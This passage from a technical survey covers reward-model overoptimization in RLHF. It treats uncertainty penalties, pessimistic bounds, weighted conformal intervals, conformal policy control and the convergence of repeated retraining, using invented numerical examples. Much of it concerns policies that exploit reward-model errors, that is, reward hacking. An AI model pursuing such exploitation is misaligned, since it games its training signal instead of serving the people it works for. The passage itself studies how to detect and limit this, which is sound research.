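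Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network should make larger errors on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from the reward. They trained it on a 3-billion-parameter language model's solutions to grade-school math problems (GSM8K), and then applied it to best-of-n sampling on three sets of problems. These are the percentages of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512:

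| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty improved every result, but on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward worked best. The penalty evidently both marks where the reward model is unreliable and favors typical responses, which for this policy are often better than the ones the reward model scores highest. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that lacked the required format first among 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Favoring typical responses would help less on a task where the best answer is unusual.

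Larger predictor networks predicted features with about half the error of small ones but led to slightly lower accuracy at n = 512. They could also reproduce the features of unusual responses, so they provided no better warning.

### Quantile intervals in GRPO

The quantile-based reward model of Pan and colleagues comes with a different kind of penalty, designed for group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This method samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage,

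A = (r − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a verbose, hard-to-judge answer scores 20 and raises the group mean to 9. Its advantage is 1.66, while a helpful answer that scores 8 gets −0.15.

The method converts the width of each response's interval into a noise variance v and subtracts the group's average v from the observed variance of the scores. The square root of the remainder, s, replaces the standard deviation. The advantage is then multiplied by s²/(s² + v), which is close to zero for a very uncertain response. Unlike a subtracted penalty, this pulls an above-average response towards the group average but never below it, so an overrated response still gets a positive advantage, only a smaller one.

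The formula also leaves the group mean unchanged, so the outlier still lowers the helpful answer's advantage. If v is 100 for the verbose answer and 1 for the other three (made-up values), the verbose answer's advantage falls to 0.40, but the helpful answer's becomes −0.22, slightly lower than before. A weighted mean might fix this.

The experiments do not include a policy trained with this method, so its effect on overoptimization is unknown, although the abstract reports less reward hacking and better alignment.

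### Optimizing the penalized score

A penalty changes what the policy can exploit. With the score split into true reward r and error e, as before, and a penalty of λu, the optimized policy is

π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β) · exp((e − λu)/β).

The last factor now favors responses whose overestimate is large compared with their estimated uncertainty. Uncertainty estimates also have errors, and optimization selects the responses whose uncertainty is underestimated.

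Suppose that response B from the invented example, which has a score of 2 and a true reward of −1, has an uncertainty of 2. Suppose also that there is a new response C that is just as bad and just as rare, with a score of 1.5 but an uncertainty of only 0.1. All other responses have a score, uncertainty and true reward of 0. With λ = 1, the penalized score is 0 for B and 1.4 for C.

| β | True reward, no penalty | True reward, with penalty | Average uncertainty, no penalty | Average uncertainty, with penalty |
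|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | −0.77 | −0.21 | 1.37 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.99 | 0.10 |

At β = 0.25, the penalty prevents most of the damage. At β = 0.1, it only replaces B with C, which makes up 99.9% of the responses. The average uncertainty also stops being a useful warning. It rises to 1.99 without the penalty, but an equally bad policy with the penalty averages 0.10.

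A policy trained to avoid uncertainty will keep it low whether or not the estimate is right, so low uncertainty during penalized training is weak evidence that the scores are accurate. With noisy labels, Coste and colleagues found that the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when PPO used the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Zhang and colleagues also report stable uncertainty under AdvPO. Both studies measured gold scores too, and those are more convincing evidence.

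### Have experiments optimized for long enough?

Some experiments have run long enough to show that policies can exploit a penalized score. When Coste and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty, the gold score still fell under both pessimistic rules. With Yu and colleagues' penalized score, accuracy fell from its peak by 1.5, 2.3 and 7.5 points on the three sets of problems, compared with 7.7, 3.0 and 15.6 points with the reward alone. These declines began under fairly weak optimization, since best-of-512 is only 5.2 nats from the reference policy. The largest decline was on BigBench-Hard, the set least like the uncertainty estimate's training data.

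*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar late collapse in a policy trained without an uncertainty penalty. The reward combined the judgments of several language models. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first but fell with extended training, while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

The strongest counterexample is PET, whose policy was still good at a KL divergence of 114 nats. PET repeatedly lowers the scores of the responses that its current reward model favors, which addresses the problem of the policy moving from one overrated response to the next. But the comparison gives only one endpoint, for a small model, so it doesn't show whether quality had already peaked or would fall with more training. AdvPO also had good gold scores, but at small KL divergences, where the policy has less opportunity to exploit the reward model.

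None of these results shows how much of the decline came from underestimated uncertainty. Errors shared by every ensemble member would produce the same curves as a penalty that is too weak. To tell the two apart, researchers could train a policy against a penalized score until well after the gold score peaks, and record the gold score, proxy score and uncertainty of each response. If the ratio of error to estimated uncertainty rose well above its level on the reference policy's responses, the policy would be moving toward responses whose uncertainty is underestimated.

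### Good responses that pessimism excludes

The penalty can make the policy reject good responses even when the uncertainty estimate is accurate. In the ten-member example, the two dissenting members might be wrong and the true reward might be 2. At β = 0.25, the exact formula would still give the response −0.60, so the policy would prefer a mediocre response that every member scored at 0. The worst-member rule is the most vulnerable to this error, because a single reward model that scores a good response too low can determine its final reward. The rule has no λ to tune, but Coste and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes lowers performance.

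A KL penalty has a similar drawback, since it discourages any departure from the reference policy, even one that the reward model can judge reliably. Uncertainty penalties are more selective in principle. The results for PET show that a policy can perform well far from the reference policy, though on summaries it was hardly better than one that stayed close. Adding a KL penalty to PET's pessimistic reward model lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%. Coste and colleagues instead found that a small KL penalty helped pessimistic ensembles, so the right combination seems to depend on how much exploitation the reward penalty has already prevented.

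Pessimism also makes it harder for a developer to reduce the reward model's uncertainty by collecting more labels. The policy rarely writes responses the reward model is uncertain about, so people rarely get to judge them.

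## Can an uncertainty estimate be guaranteed on data that the policy selects?

An uncertainty penalty protects a policy only if the uncertainty estimate holds on the responses the policy writes. There are two main ways to prove that it does. The first assumes that the true reward belongs to the class of functions the developer is fitting, which gives intervals that hold for every possible response at once. The second, conformal prediction, assumes nothing about the model, but its intervals are right only on average, and only after correcting for the difference between the old responses and the policy's new ones.

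### One confidence set for every response

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze a reward model that computes scores as θ̂ᵀz from a fixed embedding z, like the Bayesian linear head. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a true reward of the same form, θᵀz. For N comparisons, let

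M = λI + (1/N) · Σ d dᵀ,

where d is again the chosen response's embedding minus the rejected one's. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((θ̂ − θ)ᵀM(θ̂ − θ)) ≤ b, where b = k · √((q + log(1/δ))/(γ²N) + λW²).

Here q is the number of entries in z, W is an upper limit on the length of θ, k is a universal constant, and γ measures the curvature of the loss.

The true weights therefore lie in an ellipsoid around the fitted ones. Whenever they do, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

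|θ̂ᵀz − θᵀz| ≤ b · √(zᵀM⁻¹z) for every z.

δ is the probability that the comparisons produce an ellipsoid that does not contain θ. If the ellipsoid does contain θ, every interval contains the true reward of its response, even when an optimizer picks the response after inspecting them all. Separate 95% intervals do not have this property. Among 1,000 responses, about 25 would have a true reward below their interval, and optimization tends to promote those responses.

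Zhu and colleagues then choose the policy with the highest guaranteed reward. If z̄ is the average embedding of a policy's responses and v is a fixed reference embedding, this policy maximizes

θ̂ᵀ(z̄ − v) − b · √((z̄ − v)ᵀM⁻¹(z̄ − v)),

which has the same form as the penalized reward in AdvPO. When the ellipsoid contains θ, this lower bound never exceeds the policy's true average reward relative to v, and it is too low by at most twice the penalty. The chosen policy is at least as good as its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the lower bound of any other policy π. Therefore

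(true reward of π) − (true reward of the chosen policy) ≤ 2b · √((z̄_π − v)ᵀM⁻¹(z̄_π − v)).

The square root is the coverage term, which measures how well the comparisons cover the benchmark policy π. The chosen policy does not appear in this term. If the data cover some good policy well, the chosen policy will be nearly as good, even if many responses elsewhere are overrated.

The reference embedding v matters because comparisons give information only about differences between responses. Suppose two responses have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first weight, so without v the uncertainty of the first response grows without limit as λ shrinks. With v = (1, 0), that uncertainty is at most 1.

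The guarantee does not hold without pessimism. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which choosing the response with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every N above 1. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√N. They also prove that, up to a constant, no method can improve on the pessimistic bound in the worst case.

The theorem's intervals are too wide to be useful. If scores lie between −R and R, γ is 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)), so 1/γ is 4 for scores near zero and about 150 for R = 5. It grows because nearly unanimous verdicts contain little information about how far apart two scores are. For an embedding with 4,096 entries and R = 5, the theorem would require multiplying the Bayesian linear head's uncertainty by roughly 9,600k, whereas *RewardUQ* multiplied it by 0.5. So the theorem justifies the form of the penalty, but not the widths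 that people use.

### When the model class is wrong

Suppose that the true reward is θᵀz plus a remainder that no choice of weights can reproduce, where θ is now the best linear fit to the comparisons. If the fitted weights still lie within b of θ, the same steps give a loss of at most

2b · √((z̄_π − v)ᵀM⁻¹(z̄_π − v)) + (average overestimate under the chosen policy) − (average overestimate under π),

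where an overestimate is the best linear fit's score minus the true reward. More data shrink b but leave the other two terms alone. In the earlier straight-line example, the interval shrinks to nothing while the overestimate remains.

A developer who knew that the remainder never exceeded some limit could widen every interval by that limit. But the limit would have to hold for all responses, and a test on the reference policy's responses can't establish that, because the test may miss rare responses such as response B in the invented example.

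### Carrying a measured error over to a new policy

An average error is easier to measure than a worst case. Whether it remains small under a new policy depends on how far the policy has moved, and Zhu and colleagues regard their analysis as support for the usual penalty on moving away from the reference policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is too weak for this purpose. They use the chi-squared divergence instead, which in its standard form is

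χ² = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²],

where E_ref averages over the reference policy's responses. The quantity 1 + χ², known as the coverage coefficient, is the average of π/π_ref under the new policy, whereas the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm.

If e is the reward model's error on a response, then

E_π|e| = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · |e|] ≤ √((1 + χ²) · E_ref[e²]).

This inequality holds whether or not the model class is right. For response B at β = 0.25, the root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.095 and the coverage coefficient is 561, so the average error under the optimized policy can be at most 2.25. The actual average error is also 2.25 to two decimal places, because optimization has moved the policy's probability to exactly where the error is.

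Huang and colleagues' χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). With rewards between 0 and R, a KL penalty lets optimization multiply a response's probability by a factor on the order of exp(R/β). Under χPO, the factor is on the order of 1 + R/β. At β = 0.25, the ideal χPO policy would multiply B's share by about 7, compared with 749 under the KL penalty, leaving it at 0.7%. χPO would limit an excellent rare response just as much, so a developer who wants large gains has to choose a far smaller β.

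With a suitable β, the loss relative to a comparison policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √((1 + χ²) · log(|Π|/δ)/N),

where χ² belongs to the comparison policy, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and V limits the differences in reward that those policies imply. The theorem assumes that the class contains the ideal regularized policy, so it still requires a correct model class. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which no β allows DPO to do comparably well. A large β keeps the policy too close to the reference policy, and a small one lets it exploit responses missing from the data.

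Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take a reward model with a given mean squared error, whatever its cause. They show that the error limits every method that has only this reward model and samples from the reference policy. For any coverage coefficient C that some policy reaches, provided C is at least 16, there is a true reward consistent with the measured error for which the method falls short of a policy with a coefficient of at most C by at least

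¼ · √(C · E_ref[e²]).

In the response-B example, this limit is 0.56. If the error comes from misspecification, collecting more labels of the same kind won't reduce it.

The same paper proves that best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows. Its alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, also samples many responses, but accepts or rejects them in a way that imposes a chi-squared penalty. The paper proves that this method attains the best possible guarantee up to constants, and that extra samples stop affecting it beyond a point set by the penalty's strength. On GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell with best-of-n, but did not fall with InferenceTimePessimism.

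### Intervals that work for any model

The conformal correction that Pan and colleagues applied to their quantile bands also works with the errors of any other model. Given a model's absolute errors on N held-out ratings, the basic method takes the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉th smallest as the half-width of the interval for a new response. Then

P(the interval contains the new rating) ≥ 1 − α,

and, barring ties, the probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(N + 1). The only assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new responses is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1, however bad the model is. A bad model just gets wide intervals. The method does need numerical ratings.

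A policy's optimized responses are not exchangeable with the held-out ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this with weights:

1. Give each held-out error the weight w = π/π_ref of its response.
2. Give the new response its own weight, and treat its unknown error as infinite.
3. Rescale all the weights to add up to one, and take the (1 − α) quantile of the weighted errors as the half-width.

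The interval again contains the new rating with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee requires the correct ratio, a new policy that does not depend on the held-out ratings, and people who would rate each response as before. Researchers have to estimate the ratio in most applications, but in RLHF both policies are language models, so a developer can compute it from the probabilities that each assigns to a response.

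Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They created the shift by weighting the data by an exponential function, which is also how RLHF reweights the reference policy. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% with it. The weighted version raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but its results varied more between random splits because a few heavily weighted data points determined the width of the intervals.

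For the invented prompt at β = 0.25, suppose that ratings reveal the true reward exactly and that the calibration set has 10,000 responses from the reference policy. About 10 of these are copies of B, each with a weight of 749, and every other response has a weight of 0.25. The copies of B, on which the reward model's error is 3, typically carry about 70% of the total weight, so the half-width at the 90% level is 3. The interval for B runs from −1 to 5 and just includes the true value. Every other response gets the same half-width, even though the reward model scores them all correctly. If the calibration set contains five or fewer copies of B, which has a probability of about 7%, the interval for B is infinitely wide.

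### What the correction costs

Tibshirani and colleagues quote a common rule of thumb for how many ordinary data points a weighted sample is worth:

effective sample size = (Σw)²/Σw².

Under the reference policy, w averages 1 and w² averages 1 + χ², so for a large calibration set the effective share is about 1/(1 + χ²). This share cannot exceed exp(−KL), because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. For the invented prompt:

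| β | KL divergence (nats) | exp(−KL) | Effective share | Value of 10,000 calibration responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 99% | 96% | 9,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 86% | 28% | 2,800 |
| 0.25 | 4.6 | 1.0% | 0.18% | 18 |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.16% | 0.11% | 11 |

At β = 0.5 the KL divergence still looks harmless, but almost three quarters of the calibration set's value has gone.

For best-of-n, the coverage coefficient is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2, so the effective size of a calibration set for best-of-1,000 is about 1/500 of its actual size. Reinforcement learning usually moves the policy further from its starting point. At a distance of 10 nats, each effective sample requires more than 22,000 calibration responses. In the PET experiments, the ordinary PPO policy with a KL penalty was 9.2 nats from its starting point, which means about 10,000 responses per effective sample. The pessimistic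 policy was at 114 nats, where the number of responses required per effective sample has 50 digits.

Collecting ratings on the optimized policy's own responses requires far fewer ratings. In the example at β = 0.25, 18 fresh ratings would provide about as much information as the 10,000 old ones, and the basic method would apply without weights. The rated responses would have to come from the final policy, because further training would shift the distribution again.

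### When the policy depends on the calibration data

The weighted method assumes that the policy was fixed without using the calibration data. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) study the case in which a model is trained and calibrated on the same data, then used to choose the next inputs. They call this feedback covariate shift. They were motivated by protein design, where an engineer fits a model to measured proteins and uses it to propose better ones.

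The method tries each possible value for the new label. For each value, it computes how likely each old data point would have been to be chosen as the new input if the two points had swapped places and the model had been refitted. These likelihoods replace the fixed weights. The resulting set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α for any model and any rule for choosing inputs, provided that the rule ignores the order of the data and chooses only inputs that could have appeared in the original data. A randomized version makes this probability exactly 1 − α.

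In general, this requires refitting the model for every data point and every candidate label, which is impractical for a large reward model. The practical alternative is to split the data. If the calibration ratings are not used to fit the reward model, train the policy or choose β, the problem is again an ordinary covariate shift.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the full method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all with measured brightness. They trained on 96 to 384 of them and sampled new designs with probability proportional to exp(prediction/β), which is the RLHF formula with a uniform reference policy. Across 2,000 trials per setting, the intervals contained the true brightness about 90% to 92.4% of the time, against a target of 90%. But with little data and strong optimization, many intervals spanned the entire range of brightness.

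A second experiment used a neural network trained on millions of variants of a viral protein, with 10,000 held-out measurements for calibration. The intervals again achieved about 90% coverage. Under the strongest optimization (β = 1/7), more than 17% of designs had infinite intervals, while at β = 1/4 or weaker almost none did. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest using this kind of change in interval size to decide how hard to optimize.

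RLHF often has several rounds, and each round's policy depends on all the earlier data. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), Prinster, Stanton and colleagues prove that for any joint distribution of the data that has a density, there is a conformal set that contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α. Each data point's weight comes from summing the probabilities of all the orderings in which that point comes last. If people's judgments of each response stay the same from round to round, the rating terms cancel, leaving only the probabilities with which each policy chose its responses.

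The number of orderings makes the exact calculation difficult. Starting from 32 data points, the fifth round involves on the order of 50 million terms, even after simplification. The researchers therefore consider only the last few rounds, although the proof then no longer strictly applies. Using the last two reduces the number of terms to about 1,300. On protein design, this approximation kept coverage at the target for all five rounds, while the basic method and the one-round correction both fell below it. With a neural network over ten rounds, using the last three or four rounds was enough to maintain coverage, though some intervals were infinite.

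### Choosing how far to optimize

It would be natural to estimate the risk of several policies on calibration data and deploy the most strongly optimized one that looks safe. But this brings back the optimizer's curse, since it favors policies whose risk the data happen to understate. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, include the choice of policy in the guarantee. They start from a policy π₀ whose risk is already acceptable and limit how far an optimized policy π can depart from it:

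π_c ∝ min(π, c · π₀).

A small c gives the safe policy and a large c the optimized one. The risk is the average of a bounded loss, for instance 1 for an unacceptable response and 0 for any other. The method raises c from its lowest value and stops before the weighted estimate of the risk first exceeds the limit α. As in weighted conformal prediction, the estimate includes the next response and assumes the worst about it. For losses between 0 and 1, the guarantee is

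expected loss ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) · s,

where s is the average relative change in c from replacing one calibration point. If α = 0.1 and s = 0.05, the expected loss is at most 0.145. The theorem also assumes that π₀ really is safe and that the weights are exact, while the experiments approximate them.

If B were the only unacceptable response in the invented example and the limit were 2%, unlimited calibration data would give c ≈ 5. The policy could then write B 20 times as often as the reference policy does, instead of 749 times.

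Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues trained a language model with 14 million parameters to improve strings of 32 tokens, some of which broke hidden rules. More than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules when violations weren't controlled, but with control the rate stayed near the chosen limit. Limits above 60% slightly improved the solutions, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In an active-learning test on three tabular datasets, the method kept violations to the target of 20%. These tasks have clear rules for what counts as a violation, whereas for a chat assistant somebody would have to label unacceptable responses.

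All these conformal methods assume that deployment does not change how people judge a given response. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, allow it to change. They adjust a single threshold t, where a higher value is safer, and begin at a setting with no loss at all. In each round they collect fresh data at the current threshold and move to the lowest t that satisfies

(average loss on the fresh data) + (allowance for sampling error) + τ · (decrease in t) ≤ α.

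The last term on the left allows for the effect of the new threshold on the data. τ must be at least the sensitivity ε, which is the most that the distribution of losses can shift per unit of t. The theorem also requires a loss that changes continuously with t and never increases as t rises. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk stays at or below α at every threshold the procedure uses, and the final risk is at least α − Δ, where Δ is a tolerance that the developer chooses in advance. If Δ is too small for the available data, the procedure stays at its starting threshold.

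Nobody knows ε in advance, so the developer has to guess a safe value. In the invented example, with 1/β as the quantity to raise and a loss of 1 for response B, ε is 0.5, because B's share grows at that rate as it passes one half. With a risk limit of 10%, the procedure would take a dozen rounds of fresh labels to get from the reference policy to β = 0.5, even without any sampling error. A cautious guess for τ would make it even slower. Li and colleagues ran their experiments on credit default, where a lender can adjust a single threshold. A reward model can change the data in far more ways than one number can describe.

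### Average coverage and the highest scores

A 90% conformal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, prompts and the policy's responses. The intervals could fail on the tenth of responses with the highest predicted rewards and still meet the guarantee, as long as they hold on the rest. Failures are likely to follow this pattern because overestimates are concentrated among high scores.

Suppose the intervals fail in this way, and the developer then adds best-of-16 sampling to the calibrated policy. The system returns a response from the top tenth whenever at least one of the 16 candidates is in it, which happens 81% of the time. The intervals would then be right for only 19% of the responses that users see, without violating the original guarantee.

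The developer could instead calibrate for the final distribution, including best-of-16. That would restore the 90% average, but if the policy was trained on the same reward model, calibrating this way would reduce the effective size of the calibration set by at least another factor of eight. Even then, the remaining failures could be the highest-scoring of the returned responses. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues note that guarantees for particular prompts or actions require additional assumptions or more conservative bounds. The linear confidence set covers the highest-scoring response only because it assumes that the reward has the right form everywhere.

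## When does repeated retraining settle, and does RLHF meet the conditions?

The conformal guarantees above mostly hold for one policy at a time. As the policy changes, developers can instead collect comparisons of its latest responses, refit the reward model, optimize the policy again and repeat. If this loop settles, the final reward model is performatively stable, and developers can measure its accuracy and calibration on the same kind of responses it has to score.

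### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues judge a model by its performative risk, which is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters θ appear twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution. A performatively optimal model minimizes PR with both changing together. A performatively stable model minimizes the loss while the distribution stays fixed at the one that the model itself produces. Repeated retraining looks for a stable model, because each round treats the latest data as given:

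θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ) = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The coin has a feature x, which is +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx. The prediction influences the coin, so the actual probability of heads is ½ + μx + εθx. The loss is squared error.

Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. Deploying a model θ produces flips whose best fit is 0.2 + 0.2θ. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and approaches the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that value, the model gives heads a 75% probability when x = +1, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε) ≈ 0.333. That model gives heads an 83% probability when x = +1, but the coin lands heads 77% of the time. It is miscalibrated, but its stronger prediction makes the coin more predictable, so its average loss is 0.183,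 compared with 0.188 for the stable model.

### Why retraining converges

The main theorem uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by a distance Δ in their parameters, the distributions they produce differ by at most εΔ in earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
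- L, the smoothness of the loss. Moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient of the loss by at most L.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss. The gradient grows by at least γ for every unit of distance from the minimum.

If ε < γ/L, retraining converges to a unique stable model at a linear rate, meaning that each round shrinks the remaining distance by at least a constant factor. Perdomo and colleagues also limit how fast the gradient changes with θ, but the proof doesn't use that limit. It runs as follows, leaving aside constraints on the parameters:

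1. Deploy two models, θ and θ′, and refit each on its own data to get φ = G(θ) and φ′ = G(θ′).
2. On the data from θ′, the average gradient at φ′ is zero, because φ′ is the best fit there.
3. Switching to the data from θ moves the data by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, so the gradient at φ′ is now at most Lε‖θ − θ′‖.
4. On the data from θ, the minimum is at φ, so the gradient at φ′ is at least γ‖φ − φ′‖.

Combining the last two steps gives

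‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εL/γ) · ‖θ − θ′‖.

When the factor εL/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem they all converge to a single point. The distance to that point shrinks a thousandfold within 10 rounds if the factor is 0.5, but this can take 66 rounds if the factor is 0.9.

The threshold cannot be raised in general. Suppose the model predicts a number θ, the outcome is 1 + εθ, and the loss is the squared error, for which γ = L. Retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. Starting from 0, ε = 0.5 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. With ε = 1, the sequence is 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable point exists. With ε = 1.5, a stable point exists at −2, but retraining moves away from it. Strong convexity is also necessary in general. Suppose the loss is proportional to yθ, the outcome is y = εθ, and θ is limited to the range from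 −1 to 1. Retraining then jumps between the two ends forever, however small ε is. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) still gives low sensitivity relative to the loss's curvature as the standard condition for convergence.

A stable model can exist even when retraining does not converge to it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists for any finite ε if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters lie in a closed, bounded region. They also prove that if the loss is γ-strongly convex, every stable model lies within 2Kε/γ of every optimal one, where K limits how fast the loss changes as a data point moves.

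With finitely many labels, retraining can only get close to a stable point. In the coin example, 1,000 flips per round would leave θ fluctuating around 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 0.014. The general guarantee is much weaker. It requires ε < γ/(2L) and on the order of (1/(ε · tolerance))^m samples per round, where m is the dimension of the data. With ε = 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 2,500 samples in two dimensions and about 10¹⁷ in ten. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) also finds that finite samples can prevent convergence altogether.

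### How sharply the policy responds to the reward

In an appendix to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi analyze RLHF with this theory. They regard a performatively stable reward model as free of overoptimization, but argue that the theorem does not apply because the distribution map is generally not ε-sensitive. The map includes training a policy with PPO, and a small change in the reward can greatly change the optimal policy. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) makes the related point that optimizing a misspecified reward may cause a discontinuous jump in the policy.

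Without a KL penalty, such jumps are easy to produce. If two responses have scores of 1.00 and 1.01, the optimal policy always writes the second, and a change of 0.02 in one score reverses its choice. The KL penalty removes the discontinuity. Suppose a new reward model differs from the old one by at most δ on every response, and imagine changing the rewards gradually from old to new. If Δ(y) is the total change for response y, the exact solution π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z changes each probability at the rate

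π(y) · (Δ(y) − average Δ)/β.

Δ(y) is never more than 2δ from its average. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses, is half the sum of the absolute changes. It is therefore at most

½ · 2δ/β = δ/β.

The sensitivity of the exact policy is finite for every β above zero, but it can grow as 1/β. This growth is real, not an artefact of a loose bound. If two responses are equally likely and one's score rises by a small δ while the other's falls by δ, the policy shifts by about δ/(2β). With β = 1, a change of 0.1 in the scores moves at most 10% of the policy's probability. With β = 0.1, the bound is 100%, which doesn't rule out any shift.

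Wolf and colleagues used β = 0.0001. At that value, the bound reaches 100% once scores change by 0.0001, and a lead of only 0.01 would multiply a response's odds by e¹⁰⁰ under the exact solution. The theorem therefore can't guarantee convergence here, but retraining can still converge because the theorem's condition is sufficient, not necessary. PPO also stopped after 6,000 steps, which may have left the policy far from the exact solution and less sensitive to small changes in reward. In their experiments, overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round.

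PPO can also violate the assumption that D(θ) depends only on the current reward model, because two PPO runs against the same reward model can produce different policies. If each round starts from the previous round's policy, the data depend on the loop's history as well. Restarting every round from the same reference policy removes that dependence but requires repeating earlier training.

### The Bradley–Terry loss flattens

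The condition also depends on γ, the curvature of the loss. As in the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, γ is small when a reward model is confident. The curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss falls from 0.25 at a predicted lead of 0 to about 0.007 at a lead of 5. The loss is also completely flat along any change in the weights that does not affect the predicted leads. Penalizing large weights would guarantee some curvature, but it would also shrink the scores.

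We can roughly calculate how much shrinking the theorem requires for a linear reward model θᵀz whose embeddings have length at most 1, with (λ/2)‖θ‖² added to its loss.

- Changing θ by a distance Δ changes every score by at most Δ, the policy by at most Δ/β, and the distribution of pairs by at most 2Δ/β.
- The loss uses only the difference between a pair's embeddings. Two such differences are at most 4 apart, so ε is at most 8/β.
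- For small weights, L is about ½. If the penalty supplies the curvature, γ = λ, and the condition ε < γ/L becomes λ > 4/β.
- A penalty that strong keeps the length of θ below about β/4. No lead can then exceed about β/2, so optimization multiplies the odds between two responses by at most e^(1/2), or about 1.6.

In the earlier examples, optimization multiplied some odds by thousands. The comparisons can't add much curvature in a large model, because with q entries in the embedding, the curvature in the flattest direction is at most 1/q, or about 0.0002 for 4,096 entries. Sharper bounds would improve these constants, but for a linear reward model the theorem seems to guarantee convergence only when optimization barely changes the policy.

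It is easier to guarantee that a stable reward model exists. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex for a linear head on frozen embeddings, and a developer can cap the length of the weight vector. If the developer does so and the KL-regularized optimization is exact, a stable reward model exists for every β above zero. If the developer trains the whole network, the loss is no longer convex in the parameters and this argument fails.

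### Settling outside the theorem

The theorem covers loops that change outcomes, as in the coin example, but basic RLHF changes only which responses appear. If the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly and has unlimited labels, the same reward model fits best under any policy that gives every response some probability. A KL-regularized policy does this for every response that the reference policy could produce. Retraining then finds the true reward in one round, up to the arbitrary constant for each prompt, however large ε is. Sensitivity becomes a problem when the reward model is misspecified, when a penalty distorts the fit, or when a finite sample misses important responses.

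The invented response B shows how leaving responses out of the comparisons can keep repeated retraining from settling. Suppose β = 0.25 and the reward model gives B a score of 2 whenever no comparison includes it.

1. The first policy writes B 75% of the time, so the new comparisons reveal its true reward of −1.
2. The next policy writes B 0.002% of the time. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 98% chance of not including it.
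3. A reward model fitted only to this latest sample gives B a score of 2 again, and the next policy goes back to writing it 75% of the time.

Keeping the old comparisons breaks this cycle. Pooling old and new data can also stabilize a loop that is too sensitive for the theorem to cover. In the number-prediction example, let the outcome be 1 − 1.5θ, so that it falls as the prediction rises. Retraining on only the latest data gives predictions of 0, 1, −0.5 and 1.75, which swing ever wider. Retraining on all the data so far gives 0, 1, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.391, which approach the stable value of 0.4. Pooling would not help if the outcome were 1 + 1.5θ, because each prediction would push the next one further in the same direction.

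Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, analyze a related safeguard. They assume that a share α of each round's data comes from a source that the model does not influence. Only the remaining 1 − α can shift in response to the model, so the condition for convergence relaxes to

ε < γ/((1 − α)L).

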